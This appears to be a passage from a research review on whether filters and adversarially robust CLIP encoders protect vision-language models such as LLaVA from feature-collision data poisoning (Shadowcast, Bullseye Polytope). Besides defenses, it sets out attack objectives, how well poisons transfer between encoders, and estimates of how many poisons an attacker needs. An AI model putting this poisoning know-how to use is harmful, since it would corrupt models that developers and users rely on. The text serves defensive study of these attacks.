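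*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested purification against an attack that places altered images in a database a model consults when answering questions. Purifying all 335,135 images lowered the attack's success by about 65 percentage points, but accuracy without any attack fell from 82 to 70 percent. Purification took 23 hours on four A100 processors, or about one processor-second per image. At that rate, purifying the 3,500 images in Shadowcast's clean tuning set would take about an hour on one A100, so the loss of accuracy is the greater concern. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) is faster, needing only one pass per image, but is meant for classifiers. Another approach is to estimate the perturbation and subtract it. LightShed, described in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), does this for images that artists have protected against image generators.

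### Where TraceGuard fails

TraceGuard's perfect score on Shadowcast depends on the encoder that finds the neighbors. When Li and colleagues replaced that encoder with two other CLIP encoders, TraceGuard caught only 2 percent of the poisons with one and 3 percent with the other. With OpenCLIP it caught all the poisons but discarded 49.9 percent of the clean pairs, and with SigLIP it matched the original result. A developer who doesn't know about the attack can't tell which encoder will work.

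The filter also discarded 5 to 10 percent of three collections without poisons and 20 percent of a fourth that combined different sources. In the fourth, it removed 41 percent of the examples from one source and 6 percent of those from another, which could skew what a model learns.

TraceGuard can also miss poisons when there are few of them. With the BadCLIP++ backdoor, it missed every poison at each rate tested below 5 percent, although it found them all in the main experiment, where they made up about 0.3 percent of a larger collection. Li and colleagues did not vary the rate for Shadowcast, which needs a rate of only 1 or 2 percent.

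The TraceGuard paper does test attackers who know how the defense works, though again not with Shadowcast. The closest attack it tests is MP-Nav. Rewording the texts in up to eight ways hid none of MP-Nav's poisons. Optimizing the images so that their neighbors fit the texts hid a quarter of them, but the attack's success rate without any defense fell from 94 to 4 percent. This supports the argument that hiding the poisons weakens the attack, since an image can hardly lie among pictures of Biden and collide with one of Trump in the same feature space. But the attackers used only 40 optimization steps, compared with 2,000 for an original Shadowcast poison. When a different attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, used two alternative wordings, TraceGuard found 12.7 percent of its poisons instead of all of them, and the attack was no weaker.

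### A robust encoder inside the filter

A robust encoder could help with filtering even if the finished model uses the ordinary one. FARE imitates CLIP on clean images but moves less under perturbation, so a large difference between their features for the same picture would be suspicious. For a poison $x_p$ made from base image $x_b$, with $F$ for CLIP and $F_r$ for FARE, the triangle inequality gives

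$$\|F_r(x_p) - F(x_p)\| \ge \|F(x_p) - F(x_b)\| - \|F_r(x_p) - F(x_b)\| .$$

Suppose the base and target are 20 apart in CLIP's features, as in the earlier example, and the poison collides perfectly. The first term on the right is then 20. By Schlarmann and colleagues' measurements, the second is about 9 for a perturbation of 4/255, so the two encoders would differ by at least 11 on the poison, compared with about 7 on a typical clean image. If the base and target were only 12 apart, the guaranteed difference would be 3, too little to stand out. Perturbations of 8/255 would also weaken the guarantee, because they would move FARE's features further.

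An attacker who knows about the comparison would have to move both encoders' features together, which is as hard as attacking a model that uses FARE. The developer would keep the ordinary encoder's accuracy and lose only the images flagged by mistake, probably those with fine details that FARE represents differently. The comparison wouldn't catch an unaltered picture of Trump with Biden's name, because both encoders would represent it similarly.

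There appears to be no published test of this proposal on poisons. The most similar methods detect inference-time attacks. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses the shifts that perturbations cause in ordinary CLIP features, measured against a fixed set of prompts. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) edits a layer inside CLIP so that one signal stays near zero for clean images and rises for perturbed ones. This signal separated 1,000 clean images from 1,000 attacked ones. A collision could be harder to detect from its final features alone because they imitate the features of a real photograph.

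Giving TraceGuard a robust encoder could make it worse at detecting Shadowcast. Neighbor disagreement seems to expose the attack because the encoder places the poisoned images among pictures of the wrong concept. A robust encoder would keep them among pictures of Biden, where their texts fit, so the filter would have less disagreement to detect.

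## Whether adversarial training stopped poisons in image classifiers

The closest direct evidence on whether robustness at inference also blocks poisons comes from experiments on image classifiers, mostly from 2019 to 2021. In these experiments, adversarial training stopped nearly every poison that worked through features, even when the poisons had twice the perturbation budget used in training. It also made the classifiers much less accurate, and the attackers may not always have prepared for a robust network. In the experiment most like an encoder swap, which put an ordinary last layer on a defended network, a fifth of the attacks still succeeded.

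### The first result

*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* is mainly about a filter, but it also tests adversarial training for comparison. The researchers pretrained each network on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and fine-tuned it on 500 more, including five poisons made with Convex Polytope, the attack that surrounds the target in feature space. They tested 102 sets of poisons on eight network designs and counted only the sets that had fooled the undefended network.

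When the researchers pretrained the network adversarially at 8/255, 98.6 percent of these attacks failed. Accuracy on clean images averaged 85 percent, compared with 94 percent for ordinary networks. The training was meant only to defend against inference-time attacks, and they knew of no earlier demonstration that it also helped against poisoning.

The attackers in this test made their poisons on their own networks and did not adapt them to a robust victim. Deleting a random tenth of the tuning data stopped 33 percent of the attacks. Such a deletion removes at least one of the five poisons in a set about 41 percent of the time, so losing a single poison seems to have been enough to break most sets. Some of the 98.6 percent may therefore reflect how easily any change to the victim disrupted this attack.

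### A stronger attack and a comparison of defenses

Convex Polytope stops improving once the target lies anywhere inside the region that the poisons span. The target often ends up near the edge, and in a slightly different network it may fall outside. *Bullseye Polytope* places it at the center instead. With $\phi$ for the feature extractor, $x_t$ for the target and $k$ poisons $x_j$ made from base images $b_j$, the attacker solves

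$$\min_{x_1, \dots, x_k} \frac{\big\| \phi(x_t) - \tfrac{1}{k} \sum_j \phi(x_j) \big\|^2}{\| \phi(x_t) \|^2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_j - b_j\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

Only the average of the poisons' features has to match the target's, so each poison can miss in a different direction. With a single poison, the problem has the same solution as Shadowcast's. Fixing the weights at $1/k$ also cut the time to make ten poisons from 603 minutes to seven, because Convex Polytope spends most of its time searching for good weights.

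Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) used this attack to compare defenses in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. They attacked a ResNet-18, a small network, on CIFAR-10. The poisons made up 1 percent of the training data and had a budget of 16/255, twice that of Shadowcast. The victim retrained only the last layer of the pretrained network on the poisoned data. The table gives the results from the paper's full version.

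| Defense | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% |
| Adversarial training at 16/255 | 5% | 58.98% |
| Training on simulated poisons | 10% | 88.64% |
| Training on simulated poisons, then an ordinary last layer | 20% | 88.66% |
| Two filters | 0% | Over 91% |

Each rate comes from 20 trials, so 5 percent is a single successful attack. The 95 percent confidence interval is near zero to 25 percent for one success in 20 trials, and 83 to 100 percent for 20 successes. Adversarial training clearly weakened the attack, but 20 trials are too few to rank the defenses. If two defenses were equally good, their results would differ by as much as one success versus four about a third of the time.

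The row for 8/255 is encouraging for robust CLIP encoders because it suggests that a network's resistance to poisons does not end abruptly at its training budget. The poisons had twice the training budget, yet 19 of 20 attacks failed. The ratio is the same for Shadowcast at 8/255 against a FARE encoder trained at 4/255. Doubling the training budget to match the poisons lowered accuracy by another 19 points and did not measurably improve resistance.

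### Training on simulated poisons

Geiping and colleagues' own method changes the goal of the inner attack in adversarial training. The standard attack alters an image so that the network misclassifies that same image. A poisoner alters one image to change how the network classifies another, so the new method simulates this in every training batch.

It first splits the batch at random into would-be poisons and would-be targets. For the attacks in the table, each image had a 75 percent chance of becoming a poison. It then picks a wrong label for the targets and runs a poisoning attack, which alters the poisons so that training on them would push the network toward that label. Finally, the network trains on both groups with their correct labels. In symbols, with θ for the network's weights and $L_\theta$ for its error, the training solves

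$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[ L_\theta(x_p + \Delta_p, y_p) + L_\theta(x_t, y_t) \big], \qquad \Delta_p \in \arg\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{\text{adv}}(x_p + \Delta, x_t, \theta) .$$

Here $x_p$ is a poison with correct label $y_p$, $x_t$ is a target with correct label $y_t$, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the poisoning attack does well.

Suppose the simulated attack alters a picture of a dog so that the network gives it the features of a fish. The batch then contains the altered dog, labeled "dog", and the real fish, labeled "fish". A network that gives both pictures the same features can't classify both correctly, so training teaches it to ignore the change that made the dog resemble the fish. This is a narrower kind of change than the network learns to ignore in ordinary adversarial training, which may be why the method lowered accuracy by only 3 points instead of 14.

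The method also reduced the success rates of other attacks on a fixed network, though unevenly. The rate for the original feature collision attack from *Poison Frogs!* fell from 100 to 15 percent, and the rate for gradient matching, which resembles the gradient alignment in DPOison-VL, fell from 95 percent to zero. Convex Polytope still succeeded in 40 percent of cases, with a standard error of 16 points, down from 90 percent. The success rate of backdoor attacks with hidden triggers fell from 56 to 25 percent.

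Geiping and colleagues also plotted the features of defended networks and concluded that the defense changes the feature space considerably, which may hinder attacks they did not try. Such plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two or three. In *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, for example, the horizontal axis is the line between the average features of the two classes, and the vertical axis is the part of the decision boundary's direction perpendicular to that line. In an undefended network, the poisons appear among images of the target's class and almost enclose the target. Projecting features this way can bring points closer together but cannot move them farther apart. A gap between the poisons and the target therefore means that the collision failed, but an overlap does not prove that it succeeded.

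### A defended network with an ordinary last layer

A developer who installed a robust encoder in LLaVA would normally tune the rest of the model in the usual way. The 10 percent figure for simulated poisons comes from a different setting, in which the defense kept running while the victim retrained the last layer. Geiping and colleagues also tested the case where someone releases a defended network and a user trains an ordinary last layer for it on poisoned data. Four of 20 attacks succeeded, and accuracy was the same as before.

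This is the closest parallel to an encoder swap, and it suggests most of the protection comes from the underlying network. But that network was trained on simulated poisons, whereas FARE and similar encoders are trained on inference-time attacks, so a robust encoder might do better or worse than 20 percent. With so few trials, the increase from two successes to four could also be due to chance.

The rows for ordinary adversarial training are harder to interpret because Geiping and colleagues do not specify whether they continued it while retraining the last layer. If they did, some of the protection may have come from the last layer, and an encoder swap would not provide that part. In the 2019 experiment, the adversarial loss seems to have applied only to pretraining. That set-up is closer to an encoder swap, but the attackers had not prepared for a robust network.

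### What the attackers knew

Poisons often fail on a network the attacker doesn't know, for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues) compared several attacks on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions. The table shows their success rates when the victim retrained only part of a pretrained network.

| Attack | Attacker knows the network | Attacker does not know it |
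|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% |

Switching to an unfamiliar network reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate to about the same level as adversarial training did in Geiping and colleagues' comparison. The 5 percent success rate in that comparison is therefore good evidence of robustness only if the attacker made the poisons for the robust network.

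In the tests of their own method, Geiping and colleagues gave the attacker exact knowledge of the defended network. The most effective attack they found was to train a copy with the same defense and settings, then make the poisons on that copy. Simulating the defense while optimizing the poisons was counterproductive because it made the gradients too unreliable. They don't restate their assumptions about the attacker for ordinary adversarial training, but they ran every attack and defense in one framework, so the attacker probably knew the robust network there too.

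This uncertainty matters less if attackers keep using ordinary CLIP, because a developer who switches to a robust encoder would then benefit from the mismatch between their encoder and the attacker's, as well as from the robustness. The mismatch alone may help only a little, because Shadowcast transferred well between ordinary encoders.

### Poisons that lower accuracy across the board

Another line of research concerns attackers who slightly alter most or all of a training set to make the resulting model bad at everything. Against these attackers, adversarial training comes with a guarantee. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that for any classifier $f$,

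$$R_{\text{nat}}(f, D) \le R_{\text{adv}}(f, \hat{D}) ,$$

where $D$ is the original data, $\hat{D}$ is the altered data, $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the average error on the images as they are, and $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the average error under the worst perturbation of each image. The reasoning is short. If the attacker changed no value by more than ε, each original image lies within ε of its altered copy. The worst perturbation of the copy is then at least as bad as the original image, so a network that does well on the worst case also does well on the original. The guarantee requires the training budget to be at least as large as the attacker's.

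Experiments on CIFAR-10 agreed with the theory. Six attacks at 8/255 reduced an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.62 percent to between 9 and 61 percent. Adversarial training at the same budget on data from the same attacks gave between 83 and 87 percent, about the same as the 85 percent it gave on clean data. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, so the network had to learn from the worst perturbations. In further tests that measured perturbation size differently, training budgets smaller than the attacker's often worked best.

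The theorem does not cover feature collision. A poisoner who wants the model to describe Trump as Biden alters pictures of Biden, and the theorem guarantees that the model will still do well on the original versions of those pictures, which the attack does not try to prevent. Photographs of Trump fall outside the guarantee because they are not within ε of any poison. The theorem also limits only the average error. If pictures of Trump made up 1 percent of the test images, getting every one of them wrong would raise the average error by at most one percentage point.

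Even against attacks that lower overall accuracy, the defense is weaker than researchers had believed. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes the earlier consensus that poisons hardly harm adversarial training when its perturbation budget is at least as large as theirs. *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that is an exception. One version pushes each image's features away from the center of its own class, and another pulls them toward the center of the nearest other class. Images from different classes then have similar features, which makes them less useful for training. With both budgets at 8/255, the attack lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy by 13.31 points, seven times as much as earlier attacks did and as much as discarding 83 percent of the training data would.

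The second version is much like a feature collision with a whole class as its target. It shows that altering images by 8/255 can still affect what an adversarially trained network learns about its classes. But these attackers altered far more of the data than a poisoner like Shadowcast's would, and they only had to make the classes harder to tell apart. In neither version did they try to make the network consistently mistake one concept for another.

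A poisoner could also target the robustness that adversarial training provides. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, explain how with a simple model of image data in which one strong feature predicts the class and many weak features each predict it slightly, with strength η. Adversarial training with a budget ε larger than η normally teaches the network to ignore the weak features, because a perturbation can reverse them. But if an attacker strengthens each weak feature in the training data to η + ε, the worst perturbation during training only reduces it to η. The feature still points to the right class, so the network continues to rely on it. In unaltered images the weak features have only strength η, so an inference-time attack can reverse them.

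A training budget of 2ε always stops this attack, because any image within ε of the original is within 2ε of the altered copy. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, a budget of about 1.5ε to 1.75ε was enough. The attack could affect anyone who trains a robust encoder on web images, as the ΔCLIP team did. However, Tao and colleagues mostly assume an attacker who controls the whole training set, which is hardly realistic for billions of images.

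### Retests since 2024

Recent work has mostly studied filters, and there seems to be no newer test of adversarial training against Bullseye Polytope. In *SAGE* (2026), the attack succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of trials without a defense. SAGE uses a separate network trained on CIFAR-100 to compare training images with a small set of examples already verified as poisoned or clean. With perturbations limited to 16/255, SAGE and the Deep k-NN filter both reduced the attack's success rate to zero, while EPIC, Meta-Sift and Confusion Training left it at 15, 35 and 70 percent, respectively.

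The zeros for filters in the 2021 comparison need some qualification, because Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisons in the data, which a developer would not know. One of the two filters, Spectral Signatures, looks for unusual patterns in the features. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) tested it on a more realistic task, where the tuning images came from a somewhat different source than the pretraining images. The filter worked fairly well against simple feature collisions but consistently failed against stronger attacks.

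A theoretical paper from February 2026 helps explain how adversarial training weakens poisons, and why that costs accuracy. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, starts from the approximation

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2 ,$$

which holds for small ε. Adversarial training therefore penalizes a network whose error changes steeply when the image changes. Granziol studied a similar penalty, based on the square of the steepness, and proved for a simplified model of neural networks that it weakens certain poisons but always reduces how closely the model can fit its training data. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty always lowered accuracy. The poisons were mislabeled images with a visible trigger, so the results may not apply directly to feature collisions.

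If Granziol's explanation also holds for collisions, adversarial training protected classifiers partly by making them fit the poisoned data less closely. Swapping the encoder would not provide this part of the protection, because the connector and language model would still be fine-tuned in the ordinary way and could fit the poisons as closely as before.

### From small classifiers to CLIP

The basic mechanism carries over to large encoders. Shadowcast relies on a frozen CLIP encoder much as the classifier attacks rely on a frozen ResNet. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) uses feature collisions to poison reward models, which also have frozen encoders and score pictures when developers train image generators. The poisoned reward model learns to give high scores to the target's features. Poisons designed for the victim's largest frozen image encoder were enough for the attack to work. A frozen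 extractor seems nearly essential for this kind of attack. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained whole CIFAR-10 networks from scratch on poisoned data, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope succeeded in only 1 to 2 percent of cases. But Bullseye Polytope reached 44 percent on TinyImageNet, a larger dataset, so training from scratch is not always safe.

The protection is less certain to carry over to LLaVA-1.5, whose input images have over a hundred times as many color values as a CIFAR-10 image. Changing each value can shift the features slightly, so an attacker who can change more values could cause a larger total shift. On the other hand, the classifier poisons could change each value twice as much as Shadowcast's poisons could.

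The classifiers also had an easier task because they learned to be robust on the same ten classes that the attackers later used. FARE learns from ImageNet, whose classes are mostly animals and objects, but then has to distinguish two politicians. Its training may have stabilized the features that distinguish them less than those that distinguish a dog from a fish.

Some differences favor the defender. Most of these classifier attacks had to change the answer for one known image, while Shadowcast has to change it for new pictures of a person or thing, which is harder. In *Bullseye Polytope*, poisons made from several pictures of an object succeeded on 49.56 percent of new pictures of it, over 16 points more than poisons made from a single picture. If a robust encoder allowed only partial shifts, the attacker would need those shifts to point toward the concept as a whole, because matching the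 quirks of one photograph would help little.

The last layer of a classifier is also far simpler than the part of LLaVA that learns from the poisons. Because that layer is linear, Bullseye Polytope can work even when each poison misses the target in feature space. A language model could learn to separate such poisons from the target, or it could generalize from them to the whole concept. The classifier experiments don't show which is more likely.

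## Whether robust CLIP encoders withstand perturbations as large as those in poisons

Shadowcast's poisons change each pixel value by up to 8/255, but developers trained most of the robust CLIP encoders against changes of only up to 2/255 or 4/255. In small classifiers, protection extended to perturbations twice as large as the largest used in training, but CLIP encoders may behave differently.

No one appears to have published results from tuning a vision-language model with a robust encoder on feature-collision poisons. The evidence on CLIP comes from inference-time attacks, so it applies to poisons only indirectly. It suggests that a robust encoder would stop most poisons made with ordinary CLIP. But an attacker who knows which robust encoder the developer uses could still do a lot of damage with perturbations of 8/255, especially against FARE.

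### FARE at half the budget

Schlarmann and colleagues ran targeted attacks on LLaVA with perturbations of up to 4/255, trying to make the model output a particular sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. They used six sentences with 25 images each and spent 10,000 steps on every attempt. An attempt succeeded only if the output contained the exact sentence. With ordinary CLIP, all 150 attempts succeeded. With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, none did, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2 percent. With the version trained at 2/255, 2 percent of attempts succeeded.

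In the untargeted attack, any wrong answer counted as a success. Across two captioning and two question-answering tasks, LLaVA with FARE averaged 65.0 on clean images and 26.3 under attack. This average is a rough index because it combines the percentage of correct answers with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions of the same image and can exceed 100. LLaVA with ordinary CLIP averaged 1.0 under the same attack, so FARE helped a great deal, but LLaVA with FARE still lost about 60 percent of its clean score.

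### Three goals for an attacker

The same encoder, at the same budget, blocked every chosen sentence but let through many other errors. A collision is a third goal, and neither result measures it directly. Let $F$ be the encoder, $y$ the correct answer, $s$ the attacker's sentence and $x_t$ the target image. $L$ is the language model's error on a text, which is low when the model considers the text likely. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ within the budget that solves one of these problems:

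$$\begin{aligned}
\text{any wrong answer:} \quad & \max_\delta \; L(F(x+\delta), y) \\
\text{exact sentence:} \quad & \min_\delta \; L(F(x+\delta), s) \\
\text{collision:} \quad & \min_\delta \; \|F(x+\delta) - F(x_t)\|_2
\end{aligned}$$

Making the language model write an exact sentence unrelated to the picture may require very unusual features, perhaps ones that no ordinary photograph has. A collision targets the features of a real photograph, so the encoder can certainly produce them from some image. But a collision is more restrictive in one way, because the attacker has to match a particular picture, whereas any features that produce the sentence will do.

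Counting only exact matches of the target sentence also hides partial success. When one attack tried to force the sentence about selling stocks, LLaVA with FARE described a skier on a snowy hill as a man in front of a computer screen. Schlarmann and colleagues rightly counted this attack as a failure, since the sentence didn't appear. But a shift of that size might satisfy a poisoner if it went toward the intended target.

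A high score under untargeted attack would be good evidence against collisions, but FARE's low score doesn't settle whether they are possible. If a picture of a dog had exactly the features of a picture of a boat, the model would describe a boat, so the collision would also be a successful untargeted attack. If no perturbation within the budget can spoil the model's answer, then none can produce an exact collision with a picture that calls for a different answer. A spoiled answer doesn't imply that a collision is possible, because the features behind it may not resemble those of any particular picture.

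Even a high score would say little about two politicians, because a general caption that fits both could survive a complete collision.

### Scores at 8/255

Wang and colleagues, who built ΔCLIP, repeated the untargeted tests at Shadowcast's budget. LLaVA with FARE averaged 30.9 over the same four tasks at 4/255. At 8/255 it averaged 17.9, about 27 percent of its clean score. A LLaVA built around ΔCLIP averaged 45.0 at 8/255, or 57 percent of its clean score. A version that also had adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 averaged 50.3, or 71 percent of its own clean score.

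The last stage of ΔCLIP's training used perturbations of up to 8/255, which may explain part of the difference. But ΔCLIP is also a larger network than FARE and was trained on far more images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of perturbation size.

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues reported a more controlled comparison. They retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP at 4/255 on 336 by 336 pixel images, the size LLaVA-1.5 normally uses. One of their web-trained encoders, AdvXLCLIP-L, is as large as LLaVA's ordinary encoder. The table shows scores under attack, averaged over two captioning tasks and four question-answering tasks. The basic attack takes 100 steps and tries to steer the model away from one correct answer. The stronger attack does this for several correct answers in turn, then attacks the remaining images again with more precise arithmetic.

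| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, 4/255, basic attack | Captions, 8/255, basic attack | Captions, 8/255, stronger attack | Questions, 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 49.4 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 13.1 |
| FARE | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| AdvXL-G | 73.6 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial tuning | 81.2 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 30.2 |

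Under the stronger attack, FARE kept 15 percent of its clean captioning score, AdvXLCLIP-L kept 43 percent, and AdvXL-G kept 40 percent. AdvXL-G's developers trained it at only 4/255, the same budget as FARE, so a low training budget can't be the whole reason for FARE's weakness, although AdvXL-G is also a larger network. On question answering, AdvXLCLIP-L kept half of its clean accuracy. For many of the pictures, the attack found no perturbation that changed the answer, which is some evidence against a collision with a picture that calls for a different answer.

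### Stronger attacks and lower scores

Measured robustness depends on the attack as well as the encoder. At the same budget, the stronger attack cut FARE's captioning score from 39.0 to 13.0. Schlarmann and colleagues had seen a similar drop when they developed their own attack in 2024. On OpenFlamingo, another vision-language model that uses CLIP's image encoder, FARE's captioning score at 4/255 was 55.6 under an earlier attack and 21.7 under theirs, which took 40 minutes instead of about five hours.

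A robustness score therefore measures only how well an encoder withstood one particular attack, and a better attack may succeed more often. A collision attack may also be easier to run well, since it involves only the encoder and not a language model with billions of parameters.

Newer CLIP fine-tuning methods have improved on FARE, but they probably do not close the gap at 8/255. Malik and colleagues found that AdPO, which trains the encoder on the model's own answers, did better than FARE overall but was similarly weak against the stronger attack. DAFT, the July 2026 method that adds captions to FARE's loss, beat FARE in the main comparison by Wang and colleagues (not the ΔCLIP team), but that comparison used 2/255, a quarter of Shadowcast's budget. In one of their examples, LLaVA described a construction crane as a giraffe with FARE but recognized the crane with DAFT, so even a very small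 perturbation can evidently make FARE confuse things with similar shapes.

Results for targeted attacks at 8/255 conflict. In the ΔCLIP study, Wang and colleagues made LLaVA with FARE output the chosen sentence in only one of 60 attempts. Malik and colleagues report that such attacks mostly succeeded. They used 10,000 steps, compared with 5,000 in the ΔCLIP study, and attacked larger images. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has 2.25 times as many values to change as one of 224 by 224, the size on which FARE was originally trained. The target sentences also differed, and a short one such as "Please Reset Your Password" may be easier to make the model output.

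The result from Malik and colleagues deserves more weight here because a successful attack demonstrates a weakness, while a failed one may only mean that the attacker stopped too soon. They also used the same image size that a poisoner would face with LLaVA-1.5.

FARE was also less stable than the single success in 60 suggests. The exact sentence almost never appeared, but the captions got much worse, scoring 57.9 compared with 103.5 for a LLaVA with ΔCLIP. When the attacker wanted the sentence about selling stocks, LLaVA with FARE described a parked motorcycle as "a Sellwood sign" by the road. The perturbation had apparently introduced the first word of the sentence into the features, but not the rest. At 16/255, the attack succeeded against FARE in 65 percent of attempts and against ΔCLIP in 55 percent.

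Attacks on the ΔCLIP model with adversarial instruction tuning succeeded in 3.3 percent of attempts at 16/255. Some of this gain may come from the language model learning to tolerate shifted features. This would help little against a poison, because tuning on poisoned data trains the language model to associate the shifted features with the attacker's text.

### Telling similar things apart

Captioning tests mostly ask about the general content of a picture, but Shadowcast's naming tasks depend on finer distinctions between two men or two warning lights. Image classification better shows how robust encoders handle these distinctions. Wang and colleagues tested FARE and ΔCLIP on pictures from several collections under attack at 4/255, giving the encoders only the class names. The table shows the percentage of pictures each classified correctly and, in brackets, the share of its clean accuracy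 that it kept.

| Pictures to classify | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals (Caltech 101) | 64.0 (76%) | 80.4 (94%) |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 50.8 (58%) | 78.6 (85%) |
| Kinds of flowers | 12.2 (21%) | 66.8 (87%) |
| Car models | 12.7 (20%) | 88.0 (96%) |
| Aircraft models | 2.4 (11%) | 30.4 (75%) |
| Land use in satellite images | 11.1 (61%) | 5.0 (13%) |

FARE did fairly well on objects that look very different from one another but lost about four-fifths of its accuracy on flowers and car models. It lost less on pets, perhaps because it was trained on ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds. Wang and colleagues think that short fine-tuning on ImageNet makes an encoder overfit to that dataset. This adds to the earlier doubt about whether FARE can keep the features of two politicians apart. ΔCLIP was trained on web images with captions, which mention car models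 and presumably politicians. Its failure on satellite images suggests that even web-scale training leaves gaps.

These percentages may make collisions look easier than they are. The car dataset has almost 200 classes, and the attack succeeds if the picture ends up in any wrong one, so reaching the nearest one is enough. A poisoner who wants the model to confuse Trump with Biden has to reach one particular class. But a poisoner who doesn't mind which error the model learns can pick an easy pair, as MP-Nav does by selecting concepts that are close in meaning.

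The tests also stop at 4/255. An encoder that already misclassifies most car models at that budget is unlikely to do better at 8/255.

### Poisons made with ordinary CLIP

An attacker who doesn't expect a robust encoder would make the poisons with the public CLIP encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the equivalent at inference. They altered images at 4/255 to break LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, then showed them to LLaVA with other encoders. The captioning score was 3.1 with CLIP and 105.3 with FARE, about as good as FARE's score on unaltered images. Images altered to break OpenFlamingo scored 25.5 with CLIP and 108.8 with FARE.

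The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 scored even higher in this test, above 115 on both sets of images. A developer who worries only about poisons made with ordinary CLIP may therefore not need the more heavily trained version.

Malik and colleagues extended the test to perturbations of 8/255 and used several encoders to make the images. The table shows the captioning scores on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

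| Encoder used to make the altered images | Score of LLaVA with CLIP | Score of LLaVA with FARE |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 126.5 | 117.9 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 |

Even at Shadowcast's full perturbation budget, images perturbed using CLIP lowered FARE's accuracy on a set of visual questions by only half a percentage point. By analogy, FARE would encode a Shadowcast poison made with CLIP much like an ordinary photograph of Biden. Since the text also describes Biden, the poison would become a harmless, correctly labeled training example.

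These attacks aimed to spoil an answer rather than match a picture, so the analogy is imperfect. But a match also seems to transfer poorly, judging by the noise patterns that Croce and colleagues made with ordinary CLIP. Captioning scores could also miss a slight shift toward the target, though an attacker who achieved only that would need very many poisons.

Adversarial images transfer much better from FARE to ordinary CLIP than the other way around. Images made with FARE at 8/255 reduced the score of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP by about two-thirds. An attacker who isn't sure whether the developer has switched encoders could therefore make the poisons with FARE and have some chance of success against both encoders.

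Images made with the other robust encoders had intermediate effects. Those made with AdvXL-H lowered FARE's score by about 21 points, compared with 4 points for images made with CLIP. Robust encoders seem to share some weaknesses that they don't share with ordinary CLIP, so keeping the choice of robust encoder secret would protect a developer less than the results for CLIP suggest. A privately fine-tuned version of FARE would probably be similar enough to the public one for poisons to transfer.

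### Poisons made for the robust encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues released their encoders, so an attacker who suspects that a developer uses FARE can download it and optimize poisons against it. In the table above, images perturbed using FARE cut its captioning score from 117.9 to 19.1. The perturbations must have moved the features far enough to mislead the language model about most of the pictures. It is unknown whether they could also have moved the features to a chosen target.

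By the earlier estimates, a perturbation of 8/255 would move FARE's features by 12 to 32 units if the shift grows in proportion to the budget. If the base and target are 20 units apart and the attacker can steer the whole shift toward the target, the poison would cover between 60 percent and all of that distance. An attacker who needed 50 poisons against ordinary CLIP would need between 50 and about 140 against FARE. Even 140 would be only 4 percent of a tuning set like Shadowcast's. The estimate depends on class-token distances and an invented distance between the two concepts, but it gives no reason to expect that FARE would make the attack impractical.

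A measurement by Malik and colleagues is more encouraging for AdvXLCLIP-L, and it covers the features that the language model actually receives. They compared the connector's output for clean and attacked images. The cosine similarity was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with AdvXLCLIP-L after adversarial tuning. For vectors $u$ and $v$ scaled to length one,

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v) ,$$

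so the squared shift was 0.94 with CLIP and 0.10 with the robust model. The attack moved the robust model's features about a third as far.

If the shift with CLIP is large enough for a complete collision and the attacker can steer both shifts equally well, the attacker would need about nine times as many poisons against the robust model, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the shift. That would mean around 470 poisons instead of 50, and 470 is about 12 percent of a tuning set like Shadowcast's. The true number could be lower because these attacks were designed to spoil the model's answer, and one designed to move the features directly might move them further. Part of the stability may also come from the adversarially trained connector, which a developer who only changes the encoder would not have.

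The attacker may also have to accept more visible changes within the same budget. Wang and colleagues looked at images altered to force a model to output a given sentence, and found the changes more noticeable when they had made the images against robust models. At 16/255, some images made against their own models seemed to show parts of the sentence as writing in the picture. They judged a few examples by eye, but their finding fits the earlier experiments in which matching a robust network's features introduced recognizable parts of the target. A budget of 8/255 may therefore hide a poison less well on a robust encoder than on CLIP.

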